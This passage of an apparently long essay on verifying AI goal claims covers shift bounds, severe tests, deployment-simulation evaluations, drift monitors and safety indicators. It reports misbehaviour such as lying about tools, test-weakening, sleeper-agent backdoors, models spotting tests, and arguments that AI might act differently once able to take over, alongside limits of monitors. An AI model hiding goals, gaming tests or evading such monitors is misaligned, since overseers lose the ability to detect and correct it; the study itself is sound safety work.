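A verifier can estimate ε_S(h) from labelled tests, and *d* from unlabelled inputs, such as real tickets that nobody has judged. But λ includes an error rate on the target domain, so the verifier can't estimate it without labelled deployment data. People often assume λ is small.

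The coin machine shows how this assumption can fail. Suppose people insert only US quarters, both in the United States and in Panama. The inputs are the same in both places, so *d* is zero. But accepting a quarter is correct in the United States and a mistake in the machine's new job in Panama, so any classifier's error rates in the two places sum to 1, and λ is 1. The bound puts this content dependence in λ, the one term that unlabelled data can't reveal.

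The bound can also be very loose. In the coding example, the share of tickets with faulty tests rose from 0.5 to 10 per cent. If two of the available classifiers disagree on exactly those tickets, ½d is at least 9.5 per cent. The bound is then at least 9.6 per cent plus λ, compared with 2 per cent from the reweighting argument. The firm gets the lower figure because it made stronger assumptions. It assumed a limit on how much more common each situation could become, and that the failure rate within each situation would stay the same.

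### Choosing the tests

The choice of tests can limit how much an unexpected mix of classes raises the bound. In Bishop and Povyakalo's numerical example, a program passes 3,000 tests in five classes, with only six of them in the rarest class. If that class's share rises by ten percentage points in real use, the bound rises from 0.1 to 4 per cent. Running 300 extra tests in the rarest class reduces the worst case to a little over 0.2 per cent, and running 300 extra in every class restores the original 0.1 per cent.

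The coding agent's test plan already uses this idea. It includes at least 300 tasks of each of the four kinds, and ln 20 / 300 is about 1 per cent. So even if the firm doesn't know which kinds of ticket will arrive, it can claim a failure rate of at most 1 per cent for any mix of the four, as long as the tasks within each kind stay the same.

This works less well when failures depend on combinations of conditions. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software tends to fail because of specific and non-obvious combinations of events, whereas a bridge may fail because of too much of a single stress. Four kinds of task, 40 repositories, and tests that may or may not be faulty give 320 combinations. Running five tasks for each combination would take 1,600 tasks, and five tasks without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of 45 per cent in that combination.

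The firm therefore has to decide which combinations are most likely to prove it wrong. Drawing on the philosophers Karl Popper and Deborah Mayo, Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that researchers should treat a safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive severe tests. A test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it. Running the CoinRun agent on a few levels with the coin somewhere other than the end would be a severe test of whether it wants the coin, while running it on 3,000 levels with the coin at the end is not.

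One rival goal for the coding agent was to get the tests to pass by any means. The 15 tasks with faulty tests are the only ones so far that distinguish this goal from the stated one. If an agent with the rival goal weakened the faulty test half the time, it would have about one chance in 33,000 of getting through all 15 undetected. If it did so only a tenth of the time, it would have a 21 per cent chance. The firm would need 14 more such tasks, 29 in all, to bring that below 5 per cent. Those 14 would do more to test this part of the claim than another 3,000 ordinary tasks.

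Failure rates on severe tests are a poor guide to failure rates in ordinary use. OpenAI warns of this in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reports results on prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. The model gave unsafe answers to 5.7 per cent of the difficult prompts in the hate category, but data OpenAI published later show that hateful content appeared in only about 0.04 per cent of its answers in actual use. The rate in use can also be higher than the rate in tests. The model gave no unsafe answers to the difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, but in use it produced about 11 such answers per 100,000.

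### Evaluations built from real usage

Testers can avoid guessing the mix by taking their tests from real conversations, which may also reveal problems nobody would have thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) argues that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. OpenAI researchers described "production evaluations" of this sort in December 2025. They tested the method on a larger scale the following June in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026).

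To forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release, some researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast. After the release, the researchers make the same measurements on the new model's real conversations with users and compare the results with the forecast.

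Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models. OpenAI's summary of the results, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Simulating deployment was especially useful when a rate changed a lot. In 13 cases, the rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, compared with only 7 for the difficult prompts.

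The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The researchers finalized these forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

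In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21. Overall, the method didn't beat the simple assumption that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but slightly worse on average, by the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. It did better where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds in that group.

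To find where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations and compared them with its original replies. Because the conversations were the same, any difference had to come from the simulation. They then compared old conversations with new ones to see the effect of the changed mix. The simulation caused most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The weaker assumption here was that the model would behave the same way in the same situation, because the simulated situation was not quite the same as the real one. In the coding example, the changed mix looks like the main danger, with its factor of 20. The researchers suspect that they ran the model through different software from the version that served users, and say they have since fixed this.

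GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and at least 98.9 per cent of the samples in each ordinary evaluation. This is good evidence that replaying real conversations removes the most obvious signs of a test, although it doesn't prove that a model would behave identically in simulated and real conversations.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on things outside the conversation. If an unreleased agent could edit live files during the test, it might cause the harm that the test was supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the results of the agent's actions, using a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of past results and read-only access to some services. A second model was then shown a real ending and a simulated one and had to pick the real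 one. It picked wrongly 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give, when the simulator had all of them. The firm could test its coding agent in much the same way on last year's tickets.

The method itself covers only a limited class of environments. The ChatGPT study left out business customers, conversations with file attachments, people who use the models through other software, and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so its forecasts don't directly cover those groups. The researchers also warn that old conversations may not show how people will use a model with new abilities. For example, a model that gains access to email will get requests that nobody made before.

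OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurred once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million would have about a 10 per cent chance of including it. Such rare failures still require severe tests.

Outside auditors can't usually see private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. For three recent models, the forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly good for such old data. But for six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, so they have little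 in common with a long coding task. An auditor could use WildChat to check a claim about a chatbot, but would need different data for the coding agent.

### What an evaluation report should say

An evaluation report should give readers enough information to work out for themselves how far the results carry over. For the coding agent, the firm could write something like this:

> We tested the agent with version 4.2 of the scaffolding on 3,000 tasks, and our reviewers found no failures. Each task came from a different ticket from the first eight months of 2026, so we treat the runs as independent. We planted 40 failures to check the reviewers, and they found them all. On this mix of tasks, the agent's failure rate is at most 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Only 15 of the tasks included a faulty test, so the failure rate in that situation could be as high as 18 per cent. We did not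 test tickets with screenshots, which we expect to make up 1 per cent of the total. If no tested situation becomes more than 20 times as common, and the agent behaves on real tickets as it did in our tests, it will fail on at most 3 per cent of tickets. We do not know whether the agent can tell our tests from real work.

A reader who expects 5 per cent of tickets to have screenshots can replace the 3 per cent with 7, and one who doubts that the runs were independent can ask to see the tickets.

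Williams and colleagues examined about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4 and concluded that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred more than about 3 times in 100,000. They state two assumptions behind this conclusion: that there are at most ten new kinds, and that their audit finds any kind that appears at least ten times in the sample.

Such precision may be unusual. In a small pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found that nine discussed the remaining risk or uncertainty, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. Prose about limitations is useful, but a reader can't calculate with it. Testing alone can't supply the factor of 20 or the 1 per cent in the firm's statement, so the firm has to estimate both from old tickets and then compare them with the tickets that arrive.

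## Can monitoring tell when a system has left the stated environments?

If 5 per cent of the coding agent's real tickets have screenshots instead of the assumed 1 per cent, the firm's 3 per cent limit on the failure rate no longer holds, even if the agent has made no mistakes. Monitoring the share of tickets with screenshots checks an assumption behind the firm's claim. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) asks who or what handles an autonomous system's departure from the environment that its safety case covers. Somebody has to notice the departure before it can be handled.

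*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists what can change in a language model's deployment: the prompts, the users, the documents it retrieves, its tools, the feedback it gets, its refusal policies, and the model itself. No single number can track all of these, so the firm needs at least one indicator for each part of its environment class.

### What can change

Most monitoring methods look for covariate shift, a change in the inputs, such as more tickets with screenshots. In concept shift, the inputs look the same but the right responses to them change. For example, if the firm adopts a new date format, the ticket "fix the dates on this page" requires a different edit.

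*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) uses separate tests for covariate shift and concept shift. The test for concept shift requires a label for each input. For the coding agent, these labels would be the reviewers' verdicts, which arrive later than the tickets and may be wrong.

The outside facts that determine the content of a goal can change without either kind of shift. Suppose the firm sells one of its products but continues to maintain it for the buyer. The agent still receives tickets to protect "our customers' data", and the correct code has not changed, but the phrase now refers to the buyer's customers. On some theories of content, the agent's goal has changed too, as the coin machine's did in Panama.

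### How a monitor detects a change in the inputs

The simplest method is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data could have the same source. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If 40 per cent of the reference tickets are shorter than 100 words, but only 15 per cent of the latest tickets are, the gap at 100 words is 25 percentage points. The monitor finds the largest gap across all lengths and raises an alarm if a gap that large is unlikely to arise by chance.

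A two-sample test needs a batch of inputs, while an out-of-distribution score rates each input separately. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which monitors decisions made by language models, averages a model's final-layer activity over the input text and measures how far the result is from its nearest neighbours in a set of reference inputs. It also runs two-sample tests on recent decisions. Each alarm level was set so that at most 5 per cent of simulated input streams without any shift caused a false alarm.

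False alarms add up when a monitor runs for a long time. If the firm ran one test a day, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97 per cent. Engineers who get many false alarms will probably start to ignore them.

A conformal test martingale avoids this by keeping a running total of the evidence against "nothing has changed". We can think of the total as the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets on each new ticket. The monitor gives the ticket a score, such as its distance from the reference tickets, and works out *p*, the share of reference scores that are no higher. If nothing has changed, *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Before the ticket arrives, the gambler chooses a stake η between −2 and 2, and the result multiplies his money by

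1 + η(p − ½).

If nothing has changed, *p* averages ½, so this factor averages 1 whatever stake he chooses, and he can't expect to gain. But if the tickets change and *p* is 0.8 every time, a stake of 1 multiplies his money by 1.3 per ticket, and he has more than £100 after 18 tickets.

The firm could raise an alarm when the gambler's money reaches £100. Let *P* be the probability that this happens by some date even though nothing has changed, and suppose he stops betting as soon as he has £100. Stopping can't make a fair game favourable, so his expected money on that date is still at most £1. It is also at least £100 × *P*, because he has at least £100 with probability *P* and can never have less than nothing. Therefore 100*P* ≤ 1, and *P* is at most 1 per cent. This holds for any date, so the chance of ever having a false alarm is also at most 1 per cent. This result is known as Ville's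 inequality, and *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) uses the same threshold of 100 as an example.

In practice the firm can only estimate *p*, because it has a limited number of reference tickets. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) corrects for this by charging the gambler for the possible error each time he bets. With 3,000 reference tickets, the firm can be 99 per cent confident that every estimate of *p* is within 0.03 of the true value. The gambler then gains on average only if *p* differs from ½ by more than 0.03 on average, and the lifetime chance of a false alarm is at most 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01, or just under 2 per cent.

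A long quiet period makes a shift harder to detect, because the gambler loses money on these charges while nothing is changing. Liu and colleagues found that an earlier method's typical delay grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 quiet observations. Their method in effect divides the £1 among many gamblers who start betting at different times, so one starts just after the shift with his share intact. After 4,000 to 8,000 quiet observations, it detected shifts two to five times faster than the older methods.

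The gambler who starts at about the 4,000th ticket has only about 1/4,000 of the £1. If his money grows by 10 per cent per ticket, he needs about 87 tickets to reach £1 and another 48 to reach £100. If he started after 40,000 quiet tickets, reaching £1 would take about 111. Liu and colleagues prove that every monitor with a limit on its lifetime chance of a false alarm has a delay that grows logarithmically with the length of the quiet period.

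Some monitors guarantee only a minimum average time before a false alarm. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method. With a threshold of 100, it runs for at least about 100 observations on average before a false alarm, so a firm with 100 tickets a day might get one every day. Readers therefore need to know which guarantee comes with a monitor's threshold.

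### Results for language models and agents

A monitor with a narrow measure quickly detects the change it was designed for but may miss others, while one with a broad measure is less sensitive. Zhou and colleagues' monitor repeatedly updates its estimate of what has changed, so its designer doesn't have to choose a measure in advance. In one version, a language model processes the texts that have arrived and generates yes-or-no questions whose answers may have shifted. When the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience rose from 52 to 88 per cent, the model generated a question about ambience. This version was only slightly slower than a monitor set to measure the right change from the start, and it needed just 30 reference reviews.

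Zhou and colleagues also studied an AI scribe that drafts clinical notes for doctors at the University of California, San Francisco. They used drafts and the doctors' edits from the 60 days before and after a model update. Their adaptive monitors detected the change much faster than fixed ones. Many of the rheumatologists who used the scribe said the update had improved the notes, so it would have been wrong to treat these alarms as signs of harm.

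Suppliers often don't announce such updates, which is a problem for a claim that names one version of a model. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for an auditor who can only send prompts to the model. The auditor gives the same prompts to the certified version and the current one, scores both sets of answers for a property such as toxicity, and bets that the scores differ. The test can tolerate small differences by deducting a fixed amount for each bet.

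Richter and colleagues tried this on models whose safety training they had undone. Even for the Llama 3 versions that had changed least, the test detected the change almost 80 per cent of the time within 2,000 prompts. When nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm less than 5 per cent of the time. But the test covers only the behaviour that the auditor scores, so an auditor who scores only toxicity could miss a model becoming less honest.

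In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) monitored the scores of four programs that flag harmful prompts. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected 86.8 per cent of the shifts in the prompts, with an average delay of 39.7 inputs when it compared the latest 100 scores with a fixed reference set. These shifts were easy to detect because most of the new prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were not. On more varied traffic, like a real service's, false alarms became 5.4 times as common unless Leong recalibrated the monitor.

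There is less evidence about agents. In *Recursive Governance* (2026), a monitor flagged all seven simulated agents whose behaviour the researchers had made drift, and none of the other ten. The drifting agents all scored at least 3.3 times the alarm level, so this was an easy test too. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) deals with the harder case of agents that interact. These agents drift naturally, which makes a fixed baseline useless, so the alarm limits have to adapt. But a baseline that adapts to the agents may also adapt to a gradual change that should void the claim, such as the slow narrowing of "the economy" to California.

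None of these methods measures harm directly. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) reports an experiment in which a shift reduced a classifier's accuracy by more than 10 per cent. Only a small fraction of 50 conformal test martingales detected the shift, even though it came after a period of normal operation. Someone usually has to check a sample of the system's work to find out whether a shift is harmful.

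### Limits on learning to detect outside inputs

Better detectors won't remove every difficulty. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study detectors that learn only from inputs inside the intended range. Such a detector succeeds if, as it gets more examples, its errors approach the lowest level that any of the available rules could achieve, whatever the outside inputs turn out to be. They prove that no algorithm can do this in general.

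Monitoring may not detect that a system has left the stated environments, partly because the same input can occur inside and outside them. Suppose the ticket "give the test account access to the logs" could come from an engineer, inside the stated environments, or from an intruder, outside them. Suppose also that flagging an engineer's ticket is as bad as accepting an intruder's. The best rule is then to accept such tickets if intruders rarely send them, and to flag them if intruders send most of them. The firm's examples all come from engineers, so the firm can't use them to tell which rule is better.

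Learning can fail even when inside and outside inputs don't overlap, if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the available rules have limited complexity. Outside inputs could be anywhere that inside inputs are not, and no limited set of rules can fit every possible boundary between them. Fang and colleagues show that, for ordinary fully connected neural networks, learning is possible in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible tickets of up to a thousand words is finite, but far too large for this to help the firm.

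These theorems allow for success in narrower cases. Detection is learnable, for example, when outside images clearly differ from inside ones in both subject and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) uses a weaker definition of learning, under which several, but not all, of the negative results become positive. Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere. The firm could make the problem easier by choosing boundaries that are simple to check. A program can recognise "tickets without attachments" without any learning, which is easier than recognising "ordinary tickets" because nobody can say exactly which tickets are ordinary.

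### Environments that look alike to the system

If goals have wide content, there is a further limit that no choice of detector can overcome. Suppose that the agent's inputs and internal activity follow the same pattern in environments *e*₁ and *e*₂. A monitor that uses only those inputs and that activity then has the same information in both, so

P(alarm in e₂) = P(alarm in e₁).

If the firm has limited the lifetime chance of a false alarm in *e*₁ to 1 per cent, the chance that the monitor will ever react to a move to *e*₂ is also at most 1 per cent. Making the monitor more sensitive would increase alarms equally in both environments.

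Reading an agent's activations won't reveal a change in its environment if nothing about the change has reached the agent. That was the case when the firm sold the product and the tickets and the code stayed the same. It is also the case when someone moves an agent from a perfect copy of a database to the live one, or when a thief uses an engineer's account and writes as the engineer would.

Some indicators therefore have to measure conditions outside the system: who is using it, what its tools are connected to, and what people do with its outputs. The firm can call the people listed as having written a few randomly chosen tickets. It can run a separate program that keeps trying to reach the internet from the agent's machine. It can also ask the engineers what they currently mean by "release".

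A developer might instead give the agent the missing information, for instance by attaching a verified identity to every ticket. The two environments would then look different to the agent. But the identity is useful only if someone has checked it, so an outside check is still needed, just at an earlier point.

### Safety performance indicators

Makers of autonomous vehicles can already connect such measurements to a safety case. UL 4600 is a safety standard for products that operate without human intervention, and UL's *Intent and key principles* describes the standard's approach as "claim-based". The standard requires *safety performance indicators*. According to *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), an indicator consists of a measured quantity and a threshold, and it must be tied to a claim in the safety case that is false if the quantity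 crosses the threshold.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that a claim can also be false while all its indicators remain within their limits. Statistical alarms fit the definition of such an indicator less well. A martingale that reaches 100 could still be a false alarm, and even a real change in the tickets shows only that the evidence for the claim may no longer apply.

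For the coding agent, the firm might choose these indicators:

| Part of the claim | What the firm measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Sampled tickets that the named engineer denies writing | One |
| Tasks | A test martingale on the tickets, and the share with screenshots | 100 for the martingale, 1 per cent for screenshots |
| Tools and permissions | Successful attempts to reach the internet from the agent's machine | One |
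| Information | Files from sources that are not on the approved list | One |
| Other agents | The version of the automated reviewer, and the number of other agents with access | Any version but 2.3, or any other agent |
| Oversight | Planted faults that the engineers catch in review | Fewer than 9 in 10 |
| Meaning of the goal's terms | What each team says it means by "release" and "our customers" | Any difference from the handbook |
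| Use of the outputs | Products that include the agent's code, and who owns them | Any product not on the firm's list |

Only the measures for tasks and information use what the agent receives. The last row, which covers where the code ends up, was not in the firm's original claim. A library that the agent maintains for a website could later become part of a medical device without any ticket mentioning it.

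A single event doesn't always show that a threshold has been exceeded. If a vehicle's safety case allows for one incident of a certain kind in 100 million kilometres, one incident may be the one the developer expected. Only the records of the whole fleet can show whether incidents happen more often than that. The firm claims that its agent departs from its goal in at most 1 task in 1,000, so five departures in 5,000 tickets would be consistent with the claim. Eleven or more would be good evidence against it, because the probability of that many is only about 1.4 per cent if the true rate is 1 in 1,000.

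Counts of departures are *lagging* indicators, because they record what has already gone wrong. *Leading* indicators, such as the share of tickets with screenshots, can give a warning before any harm occurs. UL 4600 doesn't allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. Ratiu and colleagues also propose indicators that monitor the indicators themselves. If the agent causes an outage before any indicator in the table crosses its threshold, the firm knows its table is incomplete.

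### What should follow an alarm

In a dynamic safety case, the owners update the argument as the system and its surroundings change. Each indicator is tied to one claim, so an alarm shows them which claim to re-examine. For example, a new version of the automated reviewer undermines the claim that the agent is running in the stated environment, but the original test results still hold for the environment where the firm ran the tests. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers still needed research on when and how to update safety cases for advanced AI after deployment.

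Ratiu and colleagues write that a vehicle company, after finding the cause of a problem, can update the safety case, change the vehicle, or restrict its use, for example by lowering the speed limit, keeping vehicles out of certain areas, or grounding the whole fleet. An AI developer has similar choices, and should decide in advance which alarm leads to which response.

The firm should restrict the agent first, because it can do that before it has an explanation. If the agent's machine can reach the internet, the firm should stop the agent and then find out why the machine has access. If the share of tickets with screenshots rises to 3 per cent, the firm can send those tickets to people, which returns the agent to work that the tests covered.

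Even a quick response can't undo what happened before the alarm. In the earlier example, a monitor needed about 135 tickets to detect a shift after a long quiet period. As with the regularly retrained research agent, that delay is acceptable only if no single change can do great harm. If one bad change could destroy the customer records, the firm needs a barrier that doesn't depend on an alarm, such as denying the system permission to alter them.

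If the firm wants the agent to work in the new conditions, it has to test the agent there and write a new claim. Recalibrating the monitor on the latest tickets, as Leong did to reduce false alarms, would stop the alarm without providing any evidence about how the agent handles those tickets. *WATCH* (2025) mentions a proposal to use conformal test martingales to decide when to retrain a deployed system, but retraining isn't enough either, because it would itself void the firm's claim.

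If the firm can neither restore the old conditions nor test the agent in the new ones, or if it discovers that the claim was never true, it should withdraw the claim and tell everyone who relied on it, including the product's buyer. Withdrawing the claim means that the firm no longer has an argument that the agent has the stated goal, not that the agent's goal is bad. Until the firm has a new argument, it should give the agent only work that would be safe even if the goal were wrong.

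## What do such claims leave unverified?

Even if the firm does everything described so far, its claim could still mislead people who rely on it, and more testing of the same kind would not fix this.

### Drawing the boundary around good results

The party that wants the certificate usually chooses the environment class. Suppose the coding agent departs from its goal in 1 per cent of tasks, whatever the kind of task. The firm divides its work into 20 kinds and runs 100 tests of each. The chance that a given kind shows no failures is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so about seven of the 20 will show none by chance. If the firm then limits its claim to those seven, it has 700 tests without a failure, and the usual calculation gives a failure rate of at most 0.43 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The true rate is more than twice that, even though the firm has accurately reported every result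 in the class.

A boundary can also make a claim true by definition. An example is "The agent follows a ticket's instructions whenever it understands them." If the only sign that the agent understood the instructions is that it followed them, no result could count against the claim.

Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that rubber-stamp a decision. They report that one critic, Greenblatt, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and would like AI developers to focus on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues don't think the writers of AI safety cases intend them as rubber stamps, but they warn that a case could become one if it doesn't draw on risk management throughout development.

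The firm can protect itself by fixing the class before it sees any results, as scientists do when they register a hypothesis in advance. If it has already seen the results, it can run new tests. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would have less than one chance in a thousand of completing another 700 tasks without a failure. The firm should also report the 13 kinds of task it left out, so that customers can see whether the claim covers their work. They couldn't learn this from the claim "safe to use on our code".

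### Hidden triggers

Even a fairly drawn class contains conditions that no test included. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described "sleeper agents", language models they had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The models were much weaker than current ones. The researchers had also planted the triggers, so the study didn't show that such behaviour arises naturally. The context-dependent misalignment that MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 came closer to showing this, because nobody had planted a trigger.

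Detection has improved since then. Later in 2024, researchers at Anthropic found that a simple classifier could predict almost perfectly from a sleeper agent's internal activity when it was about to misbehave. They didn't need to know the trigger, but they cautioned that planted behaviour might be unusually easy to detect. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, three of four teams discovered a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. The team that failed could only send the model prompts, while the others could also study its weights and training data.

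No detector is certain to work. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note that, in the extreme case, an attacker could give a model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without the trigger. They add that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, and users bypassed its safeguards within a day.

The firm's claim may still be true if a rare trigger makes the agent misbehave. If the trigger appears in one ticket in 100,000, the agent could misbehave every time it appears and stay well within the limit of 1 departure in 1,000 tasks. A set of 3,000 test tasks would also have only about a 3 per cent chance of including the trigger. Rarity is little protection once somebody knows the trigger, because that person can put it in every ticket.

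The best response is to make the triggers matter less. If a firm limits what any single action can do, it doesn't need to find every trigger. It can also limit what the system reads. A simpler system that took its instructions from four menus of ten options each would have only 10,000 possible instructions, and the firm could test them all. A coding agent has to read code, so its developers can't restrict all of its input this way.

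### Environments that the system changes

A coding agent changes its own environment because it edits the repositories that it reads. The firm claims that the agent has no memory between tasks, but a comment it writes in a shared file on Monday may be part of its input on Tuesday. After a few months, much of what it reads could be its own work. The firm took its test tasks from code that people had written, so the tests did not cover this situation.

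*Why They Disagree* (2025), which reconstructs well-known arguments about AI risk, attributes a stronger version of this point to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He holds that a self-modifying system can always store parts of its code outside itself, so nobody can maintain a guarantee about its properties.

People adapt to a system too. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles as they get used to them. A safety record of a million miles might then no longer apply. Similarly, an engineer who has approved 500 good changes in a row from an AI agent may not read the next one carefully. The agent's good behaviour would then have weakened the oversight that its safety case relies on. For powerful AI, Dalrymple and colleagues think we should assume that distribution shift will occur.

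The firm can avoid some of this by showing that the agent starts inside the environment class and that nothing it can do in one task would take it outside. If both are true, the agent's own actions will never take it outside. This argument works for permissions, because the agent can't change the separate program that controls them, but not for the engineers' attention, which the firm has to keep measuring.

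Engineers use a related design, black-box simplex, to control machines. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains that it pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more cautious one. A verifier only has to check, a couple of steps ahead, that the cautious controller could still bring the machine back to safety. It doesn't have to show that the advanced controller will always be safe. But this works only if a safe state can still be reached, which isn't possible if an agent has already published a secret.

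### Situations that nobody can test in advance

Nobody can safely test how an AI system behaves when it has a real chance to act without people being able to correct it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base a central argument on this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 10* describes the problem they consider as how to get useful work from an artificial superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe.

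They distinguish between two periods, Before and After. Before, AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change their goals. After, they would succeed if they tried. *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a long discussion that quotes the argument in full. In outline, it is:

1. Every test that people are sure to survive takes place Before.
2. Only After does a system correctly believe that it could take over.
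3. A system may behave differently once it believes this.
4. So good behaviour Before is evidence about After only if we have a theory that connects the two, and we can't fully test that theory before our lives depend on it.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI system before it has real power to making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town before making him the real dictator of a country. The townspeople can still beat Bob up or refuse him the job, so his good behaviour is little evidence of how he would rule the country. Researchers could try to fool an AI system into believing that it had a real opportunity, or read its internal states. But they would still be relying on an untested theory of how its mind works, and the mind might change as the system became more intelligent or built a successor.

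In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler discusses the book's comparison with space probes. Engineers could only approximate the Martian atmosphere in their tests. The Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because they failed to anticipate something about the real conditions, though a space agency can at least pay for another attempt.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak replies that the move from Before to After will be gradual, because developers release one generation of models after another, each with a little more ability and responsibility than the last. In the analogy, Bob will be an intern, then a manager, and perhaps one day a real mayor, with real opportunities to misbehave at every stage. Barak finds it very unlikely that every generation would hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. He expects visible failures that grow in size,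 so if things end badly, people will have missed many chances to prevent it.

Another participant points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The fact that two environments differ doesn't show that the difference matters. (Dennett's coin machine worked in Panama too, although what counted as working had changed.)

Defenders of the book answer that even if progress is gradual and developers improve their monitoring after each failure, they can only find out once whether it catches a system that really could take over. A capable system with a hidden goal would also have a good reason not to reveal it early. Barak thinks it would take a strange kind of model to do this, one that cares only about taking over and identifies with later models enough to wait for them. One defender grants that a system might attempt a takeover with only a 10 per cent chance of success if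 it expected more powerful rivals to follow, and that this attempt would give people a warning.

Barak's reply assumes that future systems will be scaled-up versions of present ones. *Sharp Left Turn discourse* describes how this assumption could fail if somebody trains a new system from scratch with a better learning algorithm. Barak accepts the possibility, but says it should make us expect superintelligence later and worry less about current methods. A comment on *The Problem* adds that if AI systems stay near human level for several years, the first superhuman ones will arrive in a very different world, because people will already have those earlier systems.

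Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the case for doom can't be tested. In the discussion with Barak, one defender named evidence that would change their expectations, such as near-zero failure rates on safety tests within current models' abilities, but added that such evidence probably wouldn't change their overall view.

A verifier doesn't have to settle whether everyone will die. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, the critic Clara Collier says she would agree that the chance is unacceptably high, but not that current techniques must fail. The "may" in step 3 is enough to create a problem for a safety case, because the developer has to show that a system is safe. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 were visible failures of the kind Barak expects. But the models involved weren't hiding anything, so we can't learn from those incidents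 whether a model with a hidden goal would reveal it.

The developer can exclude After from the environment class, but somebody then has to check that the system is still in Before, where people can still correct it. A list of permissions isn't enough to check this, because whether people can correct the system also depends on its capabilities.

### When verifiers disagree about content

Two verifiers can accept the same evidence and still certify different goals if they have different theories of what determines a goal's content. For example, Anna and Ben both examine the advertising model that the public health office adopted to write leaflets. Anna thinks that training determines what the model's goal is, while Ben thinks that the office's choice does. They have the same weights, training records and 1,000 leaflets, 40 of which exaggerate a risk to persuade readers. Anna certifies that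 the model aims to persuade and finds no departures from that goal, while Ben certifies that it aims to inform and counts the 40 leaflets as departures, a rate of 4 per cent. Another thousand leaflets wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it is about which goal to compare the leaflets with.

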